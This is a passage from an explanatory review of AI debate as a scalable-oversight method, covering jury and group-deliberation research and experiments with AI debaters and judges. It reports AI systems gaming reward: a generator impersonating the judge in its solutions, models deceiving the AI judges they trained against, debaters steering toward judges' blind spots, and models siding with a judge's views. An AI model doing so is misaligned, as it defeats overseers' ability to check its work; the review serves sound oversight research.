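Debate ought to help bring out neglected facts. A debater who knows one that favours its side will win more often by mentioning it, whereas a student in a friendly discussion gains little by doing so. But this works only if one of the debaters knows the fact. Discussion among judges who have all read the same transcript can add less, because none of them has information the others lack.

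### Groups that become more extreme

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that like-minded people who discuss a question tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) found a similar effect in about 500 mock juries that set punitive damages, the extra money a court can make a defendant pay as punishment. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

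The same can happen with political opinions. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had small groups in two Colorado cities, left-leaning Boulder and the more conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups moved to the left and the Colorado Springs groups to the right. Opinions within each group also became more uniform, so the two cities' opinions overlapped less than before.

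A group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons to take a more extreme view. Members may also shift their views to match the others. AI debate addresses the one-sided arguments by presenting both sides, but the imbalance could return if a panel of like-minded judges talked among themselves before voting.

Polarisation makes a group more accurate when the group already leans towards the right answer. But the same process strengthens a wrong opinion, and the group can't tell from its growing agreement which is happening.

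### When discussion helps

Discussion improved accuracy in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, by Navajas and colleagues (2018). They asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

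Mercier and Claidière (2022) tested larger groups in *Does Discussion Make Crowds Any Wiser?*, which involved 1,958 people in groups of 22 to 212. On logical and mathematical problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the group's combined answer. On factual questions, it improved individual answers and either improved the combined answer or left it about the same.

These questions all had right answers, and the researchers hadn't grouped like-minded people together, which probably explains much of the difference from the polarisation studies. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, people could also correct one another's wild guesses within a group, while each group's errors stayed fairly independent of the other groups' errors.

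A panel of fifteen judges might therefore do better as five separate groups of three than as one group, since one confident person could then mislead only two others. It is less clear whether people should talk at all after an AI debate, because voting brought larger gains than discussion in a 2026 test by Carro and colleagues.

### Opposing advocates and neutral investigators

Courts can be adversarial, with each side presenting its own case, or inquisitorial, with a neutral official gathering the evidence and questioning the witnesses. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two systems in a series of experiments, many of which they collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975).

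In one experiment, researchers first gave some participants reason to expect that a defendant had acted unlawfully. This expectation affected their verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one person presented all of it. An adversarial format such as debate may therefore help a judge whose first impression is wrong.

A more worrying finding is that law students acting as advocates searched harder for evidence when the facts they had found so far went against their side, which made the case look closer than it was. For example, if eight witnesses out of ten support one side but each advocate calls two, the judge hears two witnesses for each side. The extra searching is useful if the weaker-looking side is right, but it can also take away much of the lead of a true answer with overwhelming support.

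In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, where the aim is a fair outcome, but preferred to give control to a neutral third party in disputes about what is true. This is a serious objection to using courts as a model for debate, but it assumes that a neutral and competent investigator is available. In scalable oversight, people are not competent enough to investigate alone, and the AI systems that could do it may not be neutral.

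Whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial system works better also depends on what each party knows. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) found that the inquisitorial procedure uncovered the truth more often when only one party knew the damaging fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some clue to it. An opponent needs some idea of what is being hidden to ask the right question.

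This is close to premise 2, that an opponent can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Two copies of a model that have read the same short document will usually have the necessary clues. But if one copy spent three days writing a program and the other sees only the finished code, the second copy may lack them. Developers could reduce the gap by giving the second copy the first one's notes, test results and earlier drafts.

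### When an opposing expert makes jurors doubt everyone

Even when the opponent finds the flaw, the judge has to use that information properly. The United States Supreme Court has assumed that jurors can recognise bad science if the other side attacks it. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested this assumption. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions a prosecution expert replied, and some of these replies directly addressed the quality of the research.

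Hearing from an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and they convicted more often. It didn't help them tell good research from bad, even when the opposing expert explained what was wrong with the method.

In the accuracy formula given earlier, the opponent raised both *h*, the share of false claims the judge rejects, and *f*, the share of true claims the judge rejects. If jurors who hear no opponent reject 50% of bad science and 30% of good science, they are right 60% of the time when the two are equally common. If an opposing expert raises these figures to 70% and 50%, jurors reject more of both but are still right 60% of the time.

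These jurors read a summary and couldn't ask questions, and the two experts had no long exchange. A proper debate might do better. But the result is a good reason to include sound answers in any test of debate, because a study that only counted how often an opponent exposed bad science would have made this method look useful.

AI judges may be easy to persuade as well. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (2026) reports on research by two academics in Ireland, in which skilled advocates could persuade AI judges to adopt a verdict. Oisin Suttle, one of the researchers, said that the arguments substantially shaped the models' legal conclusions. Some of this influence is desirable, because debate would be pointless if no argument could persuade the judge, but the quality of the argument should matter more than the skill of the advocate.

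### Condorcet's jury theorem

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. Suppose each of three jurors has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the majority decides. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. For any odd number *n* of jurors who are each right with probability *p*, the chance is

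P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* jurors out of *n*.

| Each juror is right | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 7 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 29% |

If each juror is right more than half the time, adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable, and with enough jurors it is almost certain to be right. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors has the opposite effect, and the verdict becomes almost certain to be wrong.

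The theorem also needs the jurors' mistakes to be independent. Adding jurors averages out accidental mistakes, but not the systematic errors described earlier.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out how much this matters. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two judges' impressions, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In the simplest version of their model, an unlimited number of judges who are each right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, will reach the right majority verdict with probability

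Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. They measured the correlation using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four kinds of task, including checking facts and reviewing code. For openly available models from different families it averaged about 0.6. With judges who are each right 60% of the time, the formula then gives 63%. An unlimited number of such judges would be less accurate than three independent ones.

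Asking the same model several times is close to useless. In most cases the correlation between repeated answers was nearly 1, and a majority vote of three barely reduced errors. Combining different small models may not help much either. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), juries of three added only 0.06% to accuracy.

Simple majority voting isn't always the best rule, even for a fixed set of judges. Li and Hai reduced losses from errors by about 16% compared with majority voting by choosing how many votes a proposal needed. Most of the gain came from accounting for which kind of mistake was worse, and a smaller part from accounting for correlated errors. The required number of votes works like a burden of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt" in court.

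### When everyone agrees

Shared errors also change what a unanimous verdict means. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court in which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. If the judges were independent, this rule would be perverse, because each extra vote to convict would be further evidence of guilt. It makes more sense if the same influence might have swayed every judge.

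Suppose 23 judges hear a case in which guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each judge votes to convict 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones. There is also a 1% chance that something, perhaps a bribe or a forged document, makes them all vote to convict regardless of the truth. Independent judges would all convict a guilty person only about 0.6% of the time, so a unanimous vote to convict is more likely to come from corruption than from honest agreement. The probability of guilt is about 61% after a unanimous vote to convict, compared with more than 99.9% after a vote of 18 to 5 to convict.

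Unanimity is less suspicious with a small panel or an easy question, because honest judges will then often agree. But if a large, varied panel nearly always splits on hard questions and then agrees completely after one debate, it would be worth checking whether a debater has found an argument that works on everyone.

### Juries over AI debates

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed using juries to supervise AI debates. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but when they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

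A debate jury has a harder task than Condorcet's jurors, who judge whatever case comes before them, because a dishonest debater can search for points the jury will get wrong and steer the debate toward them. Suppose a debate could be decided by any of 1,000 points, and a single judge would misjudge 200 of them. The judge is right about 80% of the points, but a debater who knows which 200 the judge gets wrong can try to end every debate on one of them.

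Now suppose each juror would misjudge a different, random 200. A majority of three jurors would be wrong about 104 points on average, and a majority of seven about 33. Average accuracy improves greatly, but a debater who needs only one weak point still has many to choose from. It takes 21 jurors to bring the expected number below one. And if everybody misjudges the same 50 points, for instance because they involve a common mistake about probability, a jury of any size will misjudge those 50.

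Experiments on rhetoric suggest that such shared weaknesses exist. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the manipulated side. Four different tricks each had an estimated effect in that direction, ranging from 7 to 11 points, though no single effect was clear enough to rule out chance.

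A jury could magnify a shift of that size, and a larger jury could magnify it more. Suppose each juror would choose the true answer 55% of the time, and rhetoric for the false answer cuts this to 46.4%. If the jurors are otherwise independent, the chance that a majority of seven is right falls from 61% to 42%. With 101 jurors, it falls from 84% to 23%.

Jury research gives some support for using diversity to guard against shared mistakes. Devine and colleagues found that bias from a jury's make-up appeared mainly when most jurors were alike in some relevant way. But people of different ages, politics and professions may still fall for the same statistical trick, so it would be better to choose jurors whose errors overlap least. Developers could find them by testing a large pool of people on debates with known answers and measuring the overlap in their errors, much as Li and Hai did with models.

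Several practical questions are open. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata ask, in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), how well jurors' confidence reflects their accuracy, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate and whether people and AI models should serve together. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, still treats systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

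Testing a jury properly would also require debaters that try to exploit it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each debater had to defend an assigned statement, and none had trained against the jurors. Such tests can measure how a jury handles ordinary arguments. To find the blind spots its members share, researchers would have to reward a debater for winning with false answers and measure how often it succeeds.

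## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

In most tests of debate between AI systems, researchers tell one copy of a model to argue for the right answer to a question and another copy to argue for a wrong one. They show the exchange to a weaker judge and count how often the judge picks the right answer. These tests can show whether debaters expose flaws and whether judges believe them (premises 2 to 4). Because the debaters have not been trained against the judge, the tests can't show what happens once debaters learn which misleading arguments persuade a judge.

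### Stories the judge has not read

The first experiments, by Parrish and colleagues (2022), used human debaters and hard questions about long stories. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but only when the debaters were human. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

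GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant, which argued for one answer without an opponent, were right 87% of the time when that answer was wrong and only 74% of the time when it was right. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. An opponent adds little when the judge already catches most lies, so debate may look useless with weak debaters and become useful as they get better at deception.

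Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Better debaters and stricter rules could prevent many of these errors, although a better dishonest debater would also make fewer mistakes.

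In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and software marked which quotations came from the story. The table shows how often judges were right.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
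| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

To make the debaters more persuasive, one model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and another picked the version most likely to convince the judge. This helped debaters with the right answer more than debaters with the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. But the same method helped consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate.

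This is some of the best direct evidence for Irving and colleagues' slogan, because the same pressure to persuade favoured the truth only when there was an opponent. But picking the best of 16 drafts is mild pressure compared with training. Khan and colleagues also think the result depends on the verified quotations, since without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Their models had already been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, too.

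Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is a little surprising, because people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments did much better when they could talk than when they read in silence. Khan and colleagues found that judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can't easily ask for better ones.

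### When the judge can see everything

In these experiments, the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't, a set-up researchers call information asymmetry. The judge will learn something from almost any fair selection of quotations, so part of debate's benefit may come from the debaters giving the judge new evidence, whether or not truth is easier to defend.

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read a relevant text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but half of the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer, which makes consultancy easier to beat than a judge who answers the question alone.

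Judges who could not read the text did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges who could read it. When judges could see everything, debate gave a small advantage or none, even when the judges were reasonably capable but weaker than the debaters.

Missing evidence therefore seems to explain much of the gain in the story experiments, but it can't explain all of it. Khan and colleagues' consultants had as many words for quotation and argument as two debaters together, yet judges still did much worse with a consultant than with a debate. A consultant with the wrong answer picks quotations that support that answer, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote the passage left out. This fits the economic models of disclosure, in which judges learn more when nobody can fake evidence and each side can reveal what the other would rather hide.

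Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. They suspected that their AI judges did badly partly because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge arguments. They also ran a version in which the model chose which answer to defend. Without an opponent, the judge was as likely to believe the model when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones. In the earlier accuracy formula, the opponent raised *h* a lot and *f* a little.

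### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied what a critic can contribute when the judge can already see all the evidence, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why, so neither copy had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

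The comparison condition was open consultancy, which has no critic. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
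|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had no useful knowledge to pass on. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough. The judges in these two pairs also did their own checking less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise what it had said.

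*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the solution had to build a tree (a branching network) in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out that the smallest possible total with three nodes is five, so the program should reject a total of three. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

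In the other example, a program worked for every input except zero, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program treated zero as a special case, although the program contained no such rule. The judge rejected the critic's decisive objection with high confidence.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for bad work.

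However, these results are weaker evidence about dishonest critics. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic, so they were mostly adopting its opinion. That works well if the critic is sincere and usually right. These critics had no reason to attack a correct solution, and they mostly erred by approving bad ones. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether judges can reject false objections.

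This may also explain why rebuttals made little difference. When the researchers removed everything after the opening statements, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, rebuttals let an honest debater answer misleading attacks, but these debates contained few of them.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the pattern too. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mostly because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

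### When a few fact-checks make things worse

Giving the judge a little access to the evidence can backfire. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented countries. The judge hadn't seen the descriptions of these countries but could ask another model whether particular statements agreed with them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

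| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as large as the debaters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the trouble came from having only a few.

Sometimes the judge asked the checking model about a statement that was true except for one unsupported detail, such as whether one state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the state had paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, and the checking model answered "no". The judge then held this against the honest debater. At other times, the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and trusted that debater more as a result.

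A better checking model could prevent the first mistake. The second is more worrying because a dishonest debater could deliberately cause it by including many true statements that are easy to confirm. But the questions may have been too easy. A judge with no knowledge of these countries was right 98% of the time without any checks, perhaps because the honest debater gave more specific details.

### People who start out with an opinion

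The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. Its judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued the two sides over three rounds, using scientific sources.

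Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate added about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, but about half of that came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptics the lead was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

This was a weaker test of prejudice than it sounds. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62% of the claims correctly and people with mainstream views judged 64% correctly, so their general opinions had little effect on which claims they got right.

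Opinions mattered more in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that. In the group that later read a debate, people with a false general belief initially answered the specific question correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. In the consultancy group, the figures were 38% and 60%.

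Each person then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those who had started with a false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but neither their gain nor that of the other debate readers was statistically significant by itself. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

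The improvement with debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the small difference between their final scores could be due to chance. These judges had less information than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who could rely on verified quotations and were right 88% of the time.

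Both studies make it possible to count how many people changed their minds in each direction, which matters more for premise 4 than average accuracy does. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
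| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate outperformed consultancy by protecting right answers, but it didn't correct wrong answers more often. A lone consultant arguing for a false claim can persuade many people to abandon a right answer, and an opponent makes this much harder.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people with a related question that the debaters didn't discuss. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards, but the difference is too small to be sure that the debate helped.

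Combining judgments helped more. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. When people discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

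### AI judges and AI panels

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. The table shows the accuracy of the judges that the researchers hadn't told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
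| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically clear. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so a debate could do little to help them, but a well-argued falsehood could mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to assess their arguments. They didn't vary the gap in ability directly, so this explanation is tentative.

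Some judges were also told to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to make Claude Sonnet 4 more committed to its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But judges were told both to speak from the belief and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

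Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that role-played particular people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. Carro and colleagues think the AI judges in both studies did well partly because they already knew relevant facts.

In another test, Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss the question after reading a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the rates for judges in the minority were 16.5% and 8.6%.

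In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and incorrect minorities gave way more often than correct ones. With three judges, incorrect minorities gave way 25.8% of the time and correct ones 18.7%. With seven judges, the figures were 27.8% and 11.1%. The difference between uniform and diverse panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while requiring uniform three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

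The researchers had given the judges in uniform panels their beliefs, and Carro and colleagues note that those with false beliefs may simply have held on to them more firmly. The results therefore don't establish that falsehood is more persuasive than truth among similar judges. The clearest effect in uniform panels was conformity, since minority members changed their answers about three times as often as majority members, whichever side was right. The judges in diverse panels were different models and also played people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

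Carro and colleagues list other limits. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, and answering the questions required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

### Where truth's advantage comes from

Truth usually did better than falsehood in these experiments when people were the judges. Missing evidence explains part of that, and the judge's own knowledge may explain more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, and false claims did worse only when the listener was already confident of the truth. If that held in debates too, truth would lose its advantage when the judge is unsure of the answer, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

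But nobody argued the other side in those conversations, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent matters. Among their least confident judges, 41% gave up a right answer after consultancy and 54% gave up a wrong one. After debate, 12% gave up a right answer and 62% a wrong one. So truth had a large advantage in debate even when judges were unsure, although the percentages imply that only about 30 debates had such judges.

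Models may also argue better for what they believe, as Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 debates. In most experiments, the debater assigned the wrong answer probably believes the right one, so it argues against its own view. The right answer may then win because models are reluctant to lie or bad at it, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

Argument quality alone doesn't explain the effect. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. Such arguments can evidently rate well on their own and still lose a debate.

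Models didn't always choose to defend what they believed, either. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the models, the models often switched to the judge's side. This could be a serious problem for debates in which each system picks its own answer, because both might pick the one the judge already likes, and then neither would attack it.

Elasky and colleagues' experiments avoid several of these problems. The judge could see the whole problem, no debater had to argue against its beliefs, and the wrong solutions were genuine mistakes. Debate still helped when the critic knew more than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. But no critic in those experiments tried to get correct solutions rejected. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests, one debater always had to argue against the right answer, and debate helped little or not at all when the judge could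 see all the evidence. Those tests used older models, so they would be worth repeating with newer ones and a critic that wins only when the judge rejects the solution.

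## Whether training AI systems to win favours the truth

Most of the debaters in those experiments had never been trained to persuade a judge. Premise 5 of the case for debate is that training debaters to win improves honest arguing more than dishonest arguing. Testing this requires rewarding debaters for winning and observing what they learn.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour wins. A critic that wins by finding real bugs should get better at finding them, and the model writing the programs then has to write better ones, so truth's advantage grows. But the critic earns the same reward if it sways the judge by using alarming capital letters. Tricks may also be easier to learn than the task, because a trick that fools the judge on one question will probably work on the next, while a method for solving one mathematics problem may be useless for another. Kenton and colleagues found some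 evidence of this in their 2026 experiments on mathematics. Models trained on a judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new problems as on those seen in training, while a model trained on the correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those seen in training.

### Debaters that learned to quote more

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the AI company Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt to train debaters against copies of themselves. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), that attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues had more success with a small model, Llama 3 8B, which debated questions about stories. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted.

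Training made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained a consultant. It convinced the judge more often as training went on, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less and repeated itself more. An unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's quotation, which may be why only the debater learned to use more evidence.

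Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% with a debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides. One-round debates, which allowed no rebuttal, also worked just as well as two-round ones.

The debaters that won more often with the trained judge also tended to win more often with GPT-4o, which played no part in the training. This was much less true of the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters had learned generally useful arguments rather than ways to exploit one judge's quirks. But judges can share weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to deceive the AI judge they trained against, on tasks without checkable answers.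 Their deceptive outputs also scored well on popular benchmarks that use other AI judges.

### A generator and a critic trained together

Kenton and colleagues tested premise 5 on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

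The problems resembled those in a hard American school competition, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, which stayed the same throughout. In the main experiment, only one comparison run used correct answers in training.

| What the generator's reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
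|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critic's attack | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, closing about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

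More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near the peak is much more useful than one that passes through it. With a critic, the judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the correct ones for much longer.

Without a critic, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions impersonating the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't learn to impersonate others, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

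The critic was useful even though it wasn't honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem involved real or complex numbers, but these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

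The reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached about the same peak as before. This is only a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead people during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Irving and colleagues worried that training might go in cycles, with debaters becoming honest and then forgetting how to expose lies. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching generators and critics from slightly different stages of training, and saw no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the generator about 40%.

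Nobody knows why accuracy levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved. One clue comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but made much slower progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn from them.

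### What word limits do

These results depended on limiting the critic's attack to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the attacks grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments.

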